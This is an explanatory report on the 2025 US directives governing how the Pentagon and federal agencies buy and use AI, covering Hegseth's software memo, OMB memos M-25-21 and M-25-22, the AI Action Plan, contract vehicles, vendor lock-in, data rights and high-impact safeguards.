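# The Trump administration's 2025 directives on how the Pentagon and federal agencies buy AI

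## The 2025 documents, whom they bind and what they exempt

In 2025 the Trump administration rewrote the rules under which the US government buys and uses AI. The main documents are a March Pentagon memo on software, two April memoranda from the White House budget office, and the July AI Action Plan. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025. That summer the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, companies that build the most advanced AI models. In 2026 those agreements led to an open dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over who decides what a purchased AI system may do.

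The 2025 documents mostly favor buying technology over building it within government, but they differ considerably in legal force. The rules for a given purchase depend on who issued the document, who has to obey that person, and whether the AI will be part of a military or intelligence system.

### How the documents came about

The Biden administration had set the earlier rules. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, in October 2023. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda direct federal agencies, followed with two memos in 2024, both signed by its director, Shalanda Young. Young's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, governed how agencies use AI. Young's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*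 (2024), or M-24-18, governed how they buy it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The memos stayed in place for the moment, since the revocation did not deal with what agencies had already done under the order, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) explains. The replacements came over the next six months:

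- January 23, 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14179 under his general authority as president. The text, in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18 "as necessary" and gave White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan.
- March 6: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025). Hegseth acted on his authority over his own department and relied on buying powers that Congress had already granted in title 10 of the US Code.
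- April 3: Russell Vought, Trump's OMB director, signed two memos, ten days past the order's deadline. Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced M-24-10. Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, replaced M-24-18. Vought cited the new order and two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act.
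- June: The Pentagon and OpenAI announced the first of the $200 million awards, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported.
- July 14: The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which made the awards, announced all four together. The release, from CDAO (2025), credits the office's own "organic acquisition authority".
- July 23: The White House published the AI Action Plan that Executive Order 14179 had called for. Its authors, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, were science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI adviser David Sacks and Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser. Trump signed three further executive orders on AI the same day.

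Some sources give other dates for the April memos. Villano's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* says the White House made them public on April 7, and Brookings dates them to April 15. The memos' deadlines run from issuance, so it is safest to count from the date on the memos themselves.

### What force each one has

Hegseth's memo binds only the Department of Defense. He addressed it to senior Pentagon leaders, the commanders of the combatant commands and the heads of defense agencies, who have to follow it because they work for him. It makes the Software Acquisition Pathway, a process of short, repeated releases, the preferred route for developing software in both business systems and weapons. Department components may not add their own restrictive guidance on the memo's contracting methods unless a statute requires it. The word "AI" does not appear in the memo, which covers AI as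 a kind of software.

The OMB memos reach much further, applying to nearly every executive agency, including independent regulators. The statutory definition of "agency" excludes a few bodies, including the Government Accountability Office and the government-owned laboratories that contractors run for national defense research. Under Vought's M-25-21, each agency had 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer and 180 days to publish a compliance plan. Agencies had a year, until April 3, 2026, to document safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on things like rights, safety or access to services. If a high-impact use lacks the required safeguards, the agency must stop it unless its Chief AI Officer grants a waiver.

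Vought's M-25-22 gave agencies 270 days to update their buying procedures. Its terms apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, 180 days after the memo was issued, and to older contracts when an agency exercises an option to renew or extend them after that date.

None of this binds a company directly. Vought noted in M-25-21 that the memo creates no rights or obligations for the public. According to Brookings, the government typically has to put such rules into the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the standard rulebook for federal contracts, or into an agency's own regulations to hold a contractor to them. Otherwise, an agency can write the terms into each contract, and a vendor's obligations then depend on what its contract contains. This makes the General Services Administration (GSA) somewhat important, because it negotiates contracts that many agencies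 can buy from. M-25-22 gave GSA 100 days to plan public guides to buying AI and 200 days to build a shared online library for agencies, which may include standard contract clauses.

The Action Plan has the least force of the government documents because it only recommends. *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) counts 103 recommended actions. About 19 of them name the Pentagon, according to Breaking Defense, which also stressed that the plan is not an executive order. No one has to follow a recommendation until some other legal act requires it. The plan recommends that agencies buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias," and Trump signed an order requiring this on the day the plan came out. The order directed OMB to issue guidance by November 20, 2025. OMB issued it three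 weeks late, on December 11, as memo M-26-04. The memo works through contract requirements, as GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* describes, so the recommendation binds a company only through its contract.

The four awards are agreements between the Pentagon and private companies. They do not direct any agency to buy or use anything, and each may pay at most $200 million. OpenAI's is an Other Transaction, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. An Other Transaction is a legally binding agreement, often for a prototype, that is not a standard contract and is not subject to most FAR rules. All four agreements were signed before September 30, 2025, so M-25-22 did not govern them at the time. It could have applied to them later only if they were renewed or extended, and it is unclear whether an Other Transaction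 counts as a "contract" for that purpose.

### The exemption for national security systems

Neither OMB memo applies to National Security Systems. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), at 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), limits this category to information systems that an agency runs or that a contractor or other organization runs for it. A system can qualify because of what it does or how the government protects it.

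A system qualifies by function if its function, operation or use:

- involves intelligence activities;
- involves cryptologic activities related to national security;
- involves command and control of military forces;
- involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon; or
- is critical to directly carrying out military or intelligence missions.

A system also qualifies as a National Security System, whatever its function, if classification procedures protect it at all times. The only exception, for routine administrative and business applications such as payroll, logistics and personnel management, applies just to the last function on the list, the one about critical missions, so a payroll system that is always classified still qualifies.

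M-25-21 exempts AI only while it is working as part of a National Security System, and M-25-22 exempts AI that an agency buys for that purpose. The exclusion therefore depends on how an agency uses the AI. If the Pentagon ran the same commercial model in a personnel office and a command center, the OMB rules would apply only in the personnel office.

M-25-21 applies to the Pentagon, with some exceptions. The statutory definition of "agency" includes executive departments and military departments, and the memo's exceptions for the Pentagon would be pointless if the rest of it did not apply there. The Pentagon is excused from the annual public inventory in which most agencies must list each of their AI uses.

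It is less clear whether the Pentagon has to publish an AI strategy. Large agencies had to publish one within 180 days, and a footnote exempts the Pentagon from "this requirement". But the footnote is attached to a single item in the strategy, the list of current and planned AI uses, and Vought's closing table of deadlines assigns the strategy to every large agency without excepting the Pentagon. The Pentagon therefore probably has to publish a strategy but may leave out that list.

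Intelligence agencies have more exemptions. M-25-22 does not apply to them. M-25-21 exempts them from the inventory, the list of uses in the strategy, and the high-impact safeguards, though it encourages them to adopt the safeguards anyway. They still have to name a Chief AI Officer, file a compliance plan and write a policy on generative AI.

### Three cases

A chatbot that answers personnel questions on an unclassified Pentagon network is not a National Security System, because personnel management falls within the carve-out, nothing is classified, and no weapon, command or intelligence function is involved. M-25-21 governs its use, and M-25-22 governs its purchase if the solicitation came out on or after September 30, 2025. If the chatbot only explains leave policy, it is unlikely to count as high-impact. If managers rely on its output to decide pay, promotion or discipline, M-25-21 presumes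 it is high-impact, and the Pentagon must test it before deployment, assess its effects and offer people a human review where appropriate. Hegseth's memo probably also applies if the department is having the software developed, but probably not if it is only buying a subscription.

Neither OMB memo applies to a targeting aid on a classified network, because its function makes it a National Security System. It also qualifies on the basis of protection if classification procedures protect it at all times. M-25-21's list of presumed high-impact uses includes attack measures that could seriously injure people, yet most military AI of that kind will be inside an excluded system. Hegseth's memo applies because it covers weapons, but it deals with how to buy software and contains no rules on how to use it.

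For rules on use, M-25-21 refers agencies to three existing policies: the Pentagon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, its Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, and the intelligence community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. Vought wrote only that agencies "should reference" these policies, so the memo gives them no additional force. They are also internal policies, which the Pentagon and the intelligence leadership can rewrite without going through OMB. In the matching footnote of M-24-10, Young also cited a planned presidential memorandum on AI in national security systems, which Vought left out.

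M-25-21 does not cover an intelligence agency's analysis tool, such as one that sorts intercepted messages, because that work is an intelligence activity and the exception for routine business does not apply to that part of the definition. M-25-22 would not apply even if the tool were unclassified office software. The separate exemptions in M-25-21 matter mostly for systems that the definition does not already exclude, such as an unclassified program that screens job applicants. That program would need high-impact safeguards at most agencies but not at an intelligence agency. Hegseth's memo binds intelligence agencies inside the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, but not those outside it, such as the CIA.

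### How much changed from the Biden rules

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says the April memos "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration", replacing a "risk-averse approach" with a "forward-leaning" one. Brookings compared the old and new texts a month later and found the continuity "more striking than the change". Agencies kept their Chief AI Officers, governance boards and inventories, along with testing and impact assessments for sensitive uses. Vought merged Young's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into the single high-impact category and dropped some listed examples, including AI used in election infrastructure.

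Brookings is more persuasive about the memos themselves. M-25-21 repeats word for word the sentence in M-24-10 that excludes National Security Systems. Congress also required much of what the memos contain, which limited what OMB could change. The AI in Government Act requires OMB to issue a memo of this kind and agencies to file compliance plans every two years until 2036, and the Advancing American AI Act requires the inventories. Trump's order had asked for revision rather than repeal.

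The claim that policy shifted greatly holds up better for the year as a whole. In September, after the Action Plan and its companion orders had come out, Lee and colleagues called the change in federal AI policy "significant and rapid", and the ban on "woke" AI that they describe is hard to reconcile with continuity. Brookings had suggested in May that the plan might continue the memos' priorities.

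Smaller edits in April gave agencies 16 more months to bring sensitive uses into compliance and removed promoting equity and inclusion from the Chief AI Officer's duties. The edit that most affects the Pentagon concerns reporting. Young had exempted the Pentagon from listing its AI uses individually but still required it to publish annual totals for the uses her memo covered, showing how many affected rights or safety and whether they complied with the safeguards. M-25-21 keeps that exemption but no longer requires the totals.

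## The Pentagon's preference for commercial software and computing

Hegseth's one-page memo of March 6, 2025 names existing purchasing tools and makes them the default, without creating any new process. Before the memo, Pentagon contracting officers often did not use these tools or did not know about them.

### What the memo orders

In the defense act for fiscal year 2020, Congress told the Pentagon to set up the Software Acquisition Pathway, the memo's preferred route for developing software, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOD Mandates Use of Software Acquisition Pathway for Software Development Procurements* (2025). A program on the pathway does not count as a major defense acquisition program and skips the military's slow joint process for approving requirements. In exchange, it must show that its software is fit for operational use within a year of first obligating (legally committing)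 money, and deliver new capabilities at least once a year after that.

Programs on the pathway must then use Commercial Solutions Openings and Other Transactions by default. In a Commercial Solutions Opening, the buyer states a problem and invites companies to propose commercial solutions. An Other Transaction is a way to make the award. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys from technology companies, has combined the two methods since 2016. An opening can also lead to an ordinary fixed-price contract under 10 U.S.C. 3458.

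These defaults apply only where a purchase meets the conditions of section 3458 or of 10 U.S.C. 4022, the law on prototype agreements, and only to programs still in the planning phase. A senior defense official said that older programs would switch at a natural transition point, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues edict on DOD software acquisition*. Hegseth barred components from adding restrictive guidance, so they cannot, for example, require an extra approval for Other Transactions. The memo also gave the under secretary for acquisition 30 days to write an implementation plan with DIU's director.

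The memo never mentions AI, but it governs much of the Pentagon's AI buying. A military project with an AI company often begins as a trial of a commercial product, which counts as a prototype under section 4022. The Pentagon was already buying AI this way. Its spending on AI through Other Transactions reached $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to GovWin's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 award was also an Other Transaction.

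### From problem statement to production

A purchase that follows the memo's defaults runs roughly like this:

1. An office publishes a statement of its problem. It does not need a formal request for proposals, and companies can answer with short white papers or oral pitches.
2. Reviewers pick one or more proposals, and the two sides negotiate terms. They can write the statement of work together, which the rules for standard competitions largely prevent.
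3. The company builds or adapts a prototype, and the military tests it.
4. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give the same company the production work without a new competition, as long as it chose the company competitively at the start. A different office can make this second award.

DIU aims to have a vendor under agreement in less than 90 days. Software for Replicator, a program to field large numbers of cheap drones, went from problem statement to award in 110 days, according to Lopez and Shinego in *Modern Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery, Boost Warfighter Lethality*, the Pentagon's account of the memo.

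Section 4022 sets the conditions for a prototype agreement. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, at least one of these must hold:

- a "nontraditional" defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part;
- every significant participant is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- at least a third of the cost comes from outside the federal government; or
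- a senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

A company counts as "nontraditional" if it has gone a year without a contract subject to the government's full cost accounting standards, a definition broad enough to include Microsoft.

Larger agreements need more approval. If the Pentagon expects a prototype to cost more than $100 million, the head of the contracting activity must find in writing that using section 4022 is essential to the project's success. An agreement expected to cost $200 million, the ceiling of each 2025 AI award, would need that finding. Above $500 million, a more senior official must find that using section 4022 is essential to critical national security objectives, and the Pentagon must give Congress 30 days' notice. A follow-on production award above $100 million needs a similar national security finding and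 notice to Congress.

The speed comes partly from leaving out rules that protect the government in a standard contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) describes the main differences, as does *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

| | Standard contract | Other Transaction |
|---|---|---|
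| Competition | Federal competition law applies | Competition "to the maximum extent practicable", and none required for follow-on production that qualifies |
| Protests by losing bidders | GAO or the Court of Federal Claims can hear them | Fewer grounds, with cases split among GAO and different courts |
| Cost data | Many noncommercial contracts require it | Only what the agreement requires |
| Ending the deal | The government can end it alone, but the contractor generally cannot | Some agreements let either side withdraw |
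| Intellectual property | Standard clauses are the starting point | The two sides negotiate the terms |

Some protections remain, including procurement ethics rules. Agreements above $5 million must also generally let GAO examine the company's records, unless the company is new to government audits. Losing cost data matters less for commercial software because the cost accounting standards GAO describes apply to noncommercial contracts.

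Intellectual property is probably the bigger worry. Wiley told contractors that flexible agreements would give them more bargaining power over licensing terms and remedies. GAO (2025) found in a separate review that weapon program staff do not always plan properly for the data rights they need, which can limit later repairs and upgrades. If an official forgets to ask for a right in an Other Transaction, no standard clause provides it.

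### The case for commercial buying by default

The argument for the memo is that commercial software improves faster than the Pentagon's processes can accommodate, that existing law gives the Pentagon enough power to buy it, and that flexible agreements attract new companies.

The Pentagon is slow to deliver new capabilities. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) put the average time for major programs to deliver a capability at over 12 years. Software alone could take more than 10 years under the Pentagon's traditional approach, according to GAO's *Defense Software Acquisitions* (2023).

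But signing an agreement quickly does not guarantee that the product will arrive quickly. Microsoft adapted a commercial augmented-reality headset for the Army under a production Other Transaction worth up to $21.9 billion. The headset had hardware and software problems, and the Army scaled the program back after obligating about $1.4 billion. The Pentagon's new background-check system began with a prototype agreement in 2018. Officials had planned full deployment for 2019, but the system was delayed several times, and the agency had obligated $324 million on the production agreement by April 2025. The agreements themselves can also be slow to sign. Award times in GAO's sample ranged from about one month to 16 months, and the Pentagon, in its own guide, calls it a myth that Other Transactions are always faster.

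Defenders of the memo can reply that a standard contract might have gone no better. Officials in GAO's review generally said that Other Transactions had saved them time. One said that proposals took an average of one to two months to arrive after a solicitation, compared with three to six months for a standard contract. The agreements probably speed up contracting, but whether they speed up delivery is unknown, partly because the Pentagon keeps poor records. It obligated over $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024 without knowing how many led to production. It also listed 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of prototypes, but GAO found that only seven fit that description.

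The premise about existing law also has a technical weakness, because Section 4022 covers prototypes, and an office that wants a finished product with nothing left to test has no prototype to order. Kwastel and Murphy (2026) of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, suggest in *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* that Congress could let the Pentagon use Other Transactions for purely commercial purchases. They also note that Pentagon regulations still limit prototype agreements to projects relevant to weapons. In *Telesto Group v. United States*, a protest over an Army business system, the Court of Federal Claims suggested in a footnote that a challenge on this ground might have succeeded if the plaintiff had raised it. An AI tool for personnel work could face the same challenge.

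For most AI, the gap in the statute is fairly small. The law defines prototype projects to include "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes," which fits many first military uses of a commercial model. The Pentagon can buy a mature product through a Commercial Solutions Opening or an ordinary commercial contract instead. When Hegseth signed the memo, it could use openings under section 3458 to buy only "innovative" commercial products. Congress dropped that word in its defense act for fiscal year 2026, as Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) reports. The Pentagon's existing powers in March 2025 therefore covered new uses of AI, but less clearly covered routine purchases.

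DIU has made more than 500 awards since 2016, about 88% of them to nontraditional vendors and 68% to small businesses. GAO looked at dollars rather than the number of awards, across the whole Pentagon, and found that ten vendors accounted for $35.9 billion of the $62.9 billion obligated through Other Transactions in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. Four of the ten were established defense contractors: Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon. According to the Congressional Research Service, some critics say that officials give these agreements to such companies partly to avoid oversight.

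The dollar figures overstate the concentration, since four of the other top vendors manage consortia and pass most of the money on to members. In the four consortia GAO examined, at least 80% of members were nontraditional, and nontraditional companies led about half or more of the projects. But the Pentagon cannot say how much money reaches them. About 94% of spending went to agreements reported to have significant nontraditional participation, but a traditional contractor can meet that test by hiring one nontraditional subcontractor with a key technology. DIU's record shows that a specialist office can bring in new companies. It is weaker evidence that the office's method should be the default everywhere.

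Ten of the 18 weapon programs GAO reviewed had also returned to standard contracts for production or planned to, and officials said they wanted to see costs more clearly and reduce the risk of overpaying. These programs were mostly for missiles, air defenses and satellites. Officials thought production Other Transactions were better suited to existing commercial products, so this is weaker evidence against using those agreements for AI. A department-wide AI tool could still cost enough to raise the same concern about overpaying.

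### What had changed by late 2026

The Pentagon wrote the implementation plan, and an official gave GAO a copy in July 2025. In 2026 the Pentagon was still revising its instructions on the pathway and on acquisition generally. A representative told GAO that the drafts would enter formal coordination by the July-to-September quarter.

In April 2025 the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, began an effort to speed up security approvals for software (DoD CIO, *Software Fast Track Initiative*, 2025). The same month, President Trump signed an executive order that set "a first preference for commercial solutions" across defense buying. In January 2026 the Department of Defense (2026) updated its engineering guidance for software programs, adding measures to track the programs' progress.

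Congress went further in the 2026 defense act. Besides widening Commercial Solutions Openings, it made permanent the Pentagon's power to buy software and computing by subscription or by use, according to Mondaq's *FY2026 NDAA Aims to Bolster Commercial Acquisition*. AI companies commonly sell access to their models this way. Another section, which the law firm Haynes Boone considers the act's greatest change to current requirements, exempts nontraditional contractors from rules on cost principles and cost data. This should make standard contracts easier for them and weaken one reason for using Other Transactions. The act also required the Pentagon to review how it buys commercial products and report to Congress within 180 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

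It is less clear whether buyers changed their behavior. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* (2025) compared the quarter in which Hegseth signed the memo with the next one and said the directive appeared "stillborn." That seems too harsh for Other Transactions, where awards and modifications rose from 1,849 to 2,069, or about 12%, compared with about 5% over the same months of 2024. Spending through Commercial Solutions Openings did fall sharply, from $18.4 million to $3.8 million in the Army and from $838,000 to nothing in the Navy. However, these figures may miss openings that ended in Other Transactions, and one quarter is a short time to judge an order that mostly covers new programs. In fiscal year 2025 as a whole, the Pentagon awarded 2,797 Other Transactions for information technology, 207 more than the year before, while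 spending on them stayed roughly level.

Few large weapon programs had moved to the pathway. GAO's July 2026 assessment covered 104 of the most expensive programs, and three reported using the pathway, up from none a year earlier. The three were an infantry fighting vehicle, a ground system for missile-warning satellites and a set of military GPS receivers. The last two switched after their five-year prototyping efforts expired, so the memo may not be why they moved. Another 48 programs were using modern software methods on other pathways. The assessment left out smaller programs and business systems, where switching might be easier.

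Staffing may be the biggest obstacle. Of the 48 programs that GAO assessed against leading practices, 40 reported trouble keeping or hiring acquisition staff, and one had lost 38% of its core personnel in a year. Other Transactions depend on experienced officials who can negotiate without standard clauses. Even before GAO's review reported these losses, one Pentagon component had turned down some requests for production agreements because it lacked such officials.

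### The Action Plan's defense sections

The July 2025 AI Action Plan deals with adopting AI, where Hegseth's memo deals with contracts. Its text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), makes five recommendations about the Pentagon itself:

- Identify the skills its workforce needs to use AI at scale, and train people in them.
- Set up a "virtual proving ground" for AI and autonomous systems, starting with a study of what it would need.
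- List the tasks most worth automating with AI, and switch each one over permanently once the automation works.
- Sign agreements with cloud companies and other computing providers that guarantee the Pentagon priority access in a national emergency.
- Turn the Senior Military Colleges, a group that includes Texas A&M and the Citadel, into centers of AI research and teaching.

The proposal on computing bears most directly on commercial supply. If the military runs its AI in company data centers, it competes with other customers for capacity, and in a war it might need far more at short notice. Priority agreements would address that shortage while leaving the equipment privately owned. The proposal for a proving ground is much vaguer. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* reports that it was unclear whether the White House meant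 a physical site or a simulation.

Two other parts of the plan deal with risks that a purchase agreement cannot remove. One recommends more use of classified computing and technical standards for high-security data centers, which are meant to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and civilian standards officials would lead the work on the standards. The other part recommends a program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control, and robustness against deliberate attempts to mislead a model. It also proposes events where academics would test AI systems for weaknesses. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain a model's output, which makes AI hard to rely on where lives are at stake. Even a good contract leaves a military buyer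 with this problem, because a successful demonstration does not show how a model will behave in untested conditions.

It is unclear which of these recommendations the Pentagon had carried out by late 2026. The plan set no deadlines for them and named no Pentagon office to handle the five internal ones. DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led 'proving ground' in much-anticipated AI action plan* noted that the plan assigned none of the new work to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Some related steps are on record, but they fall short of what the plan proposed. Congress permanently authorized pay-by-use buying, which makes computing easier to buy but gives the Pentagon no priority in an emergency. Arrington's office asked companies about using AI and automation in security approvals, but it did so before the plan came out.

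### Room for building in-house

None of these documents bars the Pentagon from developing its own software or AI. The memo's two contracting defaults apply when an office solicits and makes an award, so they don't cover work done by government programmers. Under the pathway, government and industry staff are expected to work together. The Pentagon also runs "software factories," shared sets of tools that let developers, users and managers work together daily, and it plans to make them the default under its software plan for 2025 and 2026. In GAO's 2026 review, fewer than half of the programs using modern software methods reported using a software factory.

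The Action Plan also allows for in-house work. It supports government research on AI and favors open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, partly because governments hold sensitive data they cannot send to outside vendors. The Pentagon could run and adapt such a model on its own computers without training one from scratch.

The Pentagon still strongly prefers to buy commercial software. A defense official explaining the memo told reporters, "We're going to buy software from software companies." The memo does not require offices to compare a commercial offer with the cost of having government staff do the work. Offices that have lost many of those staff may not have a realistic in-house option.

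## What the OMB memos require on lock-in, data and risk

Vought's M-25-22 covers the terms of AI contracts, which determine what an agency may do with a system and what it keeps afterward. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI once they have it. Both memos use "must" for requirements, often with a qualifier such as "where practicable", and "should" for recommendations, which include some of the provisions that sound strictest.

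### Vendor lock-in

Vendor lock-in is a buyer's dependence on one supplier because switching would cost too much or take too long. Under M-25-22, agencies must include terms on lock-in in their AI contracts "where applicable", but they can choose which protections to ask for. Vought's examples are:

- knowledge transfer, in which the vendor passes on what others need to know to run the system;
- data and model portability, so that the agency can move both to another system in usable form;
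- rights to code and models that the vendor produces under the contract; and
- clear licensing and pricing.

The rest is advice to agencies to ask for these protections in the solicitation, look for obstacles to switching during product demonstrations, and start carrying out the exit terms as soon as they decide not to extend a contract. A contract with a minimal clause on exporting data might therefore satisfy the memo.

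Footnote 25 goes further on pricing, favoring vendors that sell at uniform, public prices and don't give their own products an advantage over rivals'. It disfavors bulk deals, minimum spending requirements, tying one product to another, and exclusive discounts that concentrate spending with one vendor. But agencies "can seek to leverage" these practices when they compare bids, which is weaker than even "should".

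Portable data only partly prevents lock-in. An agency that stops using a hosted commercial model can take its documents, labeled examples and logs. It usually can't take the model, because the vendor owns the weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. Instructions that staff wrote for that model may also work worse on another. Rights to models made under the contract may not help much either. If the vendor fine-tuned its own model on agency data, the agency may own the adjustments but have no right to run the underlying model.

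The agency also doesn't control how long a hosted model stays available. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, the technology blogger Zava (2026) notes that Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet models 61 days later. Vought wanted agencies to ensure that the components they need stay available as long as necessary, but a vendor may refuse to promise that. An open-weight model avoids the problem because the agency can keep its own copy. The Pentagon faced the cost of switching in 2026, when it set out to replace Anthropic's models.

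### GSA's near-free offers

In August 2025 GSA announced that agencies could buy OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude for $1 per agency for a year. Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. The deals were part of OneGov, GSA's program for negotiating prices for the whole government.

The offers did not break the lock-in rules, because GSA made them before M-25-22 took effect for new contracts and footnote 25 only suggests criteria. They also had a published price that was the same for every agency, which the footnote favors. Still, a temporary discount this deep is the kind of incentive the footnote warns about, since an agency may spend the discounted year training its staff on one product and then find it hard to switch.

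The best defense of the offers is that rival companies made them at about the same time, so an agency could try several models on its own work for a few dollars. It would learn more from this than from a vendor's demonstration, but only if it compared the products.

In September 2026 OpenAI replaced its low flat fee with a discount based on usage, according to *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026). The Anthropic and Google agreements were due to expire at the end of that month. Under usage-based pricing, the agencies that had adopted the product most widely would pay the most. M-25-22 calls for transparent pricing but not for a limit on later increases, so agencies that wanted a limit had to negotiate one. It is unclear how many agencies renewed, switched or stopped.

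### Government data

M-25-22's best-known data rule is that contracts should "permanently prohibit" vendors from using an agency's non-public inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The ban is meant to outlast the contract. One reason is that a model can reveal details of its training data, a risk Vought raised in M-25-21. The ban does not cover public data, and a vendor could still fine-tune a private model for the agency's own use.

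Agencies must have a process for handling data and intellectual property, and their contracts must follow it. The ban is worded less firmly, as one of the things the process "should address". An agency that left it out would be going against OMB's evident intention, but arguably not disobeying an order.

The same list includes a limit on retention, which allows vendors to collect and keep agency information only when "reasonably necessary to serve the intended purposes of the contract". The memo doesn't set a number of days, so the contract has to specify whether a vendor can, for example, store prompts for a month to look for misuse.

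M-25-22 requires contracts to "clearly delineate" what intellectual property each side owns, but does not say who should own what. M-25-21 advises agencies to keep sufficient rights to their data and to any improvements to it, such as cleaning and labeling. A replacement vendor may need the labeled records to adapt and test its own system.

These rights also affect other agencies. M-25-21 requires agencies to share custom-developed AI code, including models and their weights, across the government, with a few exceptions, including one for code that a contract prevents the agency from sharing. An official who gives up those rights for a lower price may therefore leave another agency to pay for the same work again.

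### High-impact AI

Besides rights, safety and government services, the high-impact category covers decisions that significantly affect privacy, health, critical infrastructure, strategic assets, or access to things like housing, credit and jobs. A system still counts as high-impact when a person approves each decision, if the AI's output is a principal basis for it. M-25-22 describes the test as "the primary basis", which would cover fewer uses, but it adopts M-25-21's definition, so the broader wording should apply.

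For each high-impact use, an agency must:

1. test the AI before deployment;
2. complete an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and likely effects, which an uninvolved colleague reviews and an official signs to accept the risk;
3. monitor it for errors and harm;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate; and
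7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, finds that M-25-21 dropped the Biden memo's requirement to notify the public in plain language and its right to opt out. Brookings' finding of continuity therefore holds up better for agencies' internal procedures than for the protections given to people affected by their decisions.

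An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer approves them, people can opt out when possible, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. The memo sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, so an agency could probably overuse this exception more easily than it could justify a waiver. In all other cases, the agency must safely stop using high-impact AI that lacks the safeguards.

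M-25-22 also requires agencies to use data they have defined themselves for independent evaluations, and the vendor should not have access to that data. A vendor that has seen the test cases could train its model on them, and the model would then do better on the test than in real use.

This is hard to arrange with a hosted model, because the agency must send the test cases to the vendor's computers. M-25-21 even lets an agency without access to the underlying model give the vendor its evaluation data and collect the results. An agency can reduce the conflict by testing on government-owned systems, as M-25-22 suggests, or by keeping the correct answers to itself and using new cases each time.

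### Buying a model to flag benefits fraud

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants a language model to flag possible fraud, and issues its solicitation in November 2025. M-25-22 applies because the solicitation came after the memo's September 30 start date. If the agency had signed the contract in August, the memo would apply only once the agency renewed or extended it.

The agency first convenes a team from across its offices and decides whether the use is likely to be high-impact. M-25-21 lists fraud detection in government services among the uses presumed to be high-impact. An official could argue in writing that the flags only send claims to an investigator and so aren't a principal basis for any decision. That argument would be hard to defend if a flag also delayed payment.

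During market research, the agency should ask vendors to demonstrate their products in realistic conditions. The solicitation must disclose the high-impact use when practicable and tell vendors what documentation the agency will need. It should also ask for protections against lock-in.

Before choosing a vendor, the agency must test the proposed systems as far as practicable. The test data should resemble real claims and have the same rate of fraud. Suppose 1% of a million claims are fraudulent, and the model catches 90% of the frauds but also flags 5% of honest claims. It would correctly flag 9,000 claims and wrongly flag 49,500, so about 15% of its flags would be correct. If half the claims in the test set were fraudulent, about 95% of the same model's flags would be correct.

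The contract must then include terms on lock-in, training, retention and ownership, and let the agency test the model regularly. M-25-22 also encourages agencies to require vendors either to meet performance standards before installing a new version or to restore the old version if the new one fails. Before launch, the agency must authorize the system to operate, finish the impact assessment and train its investigators.

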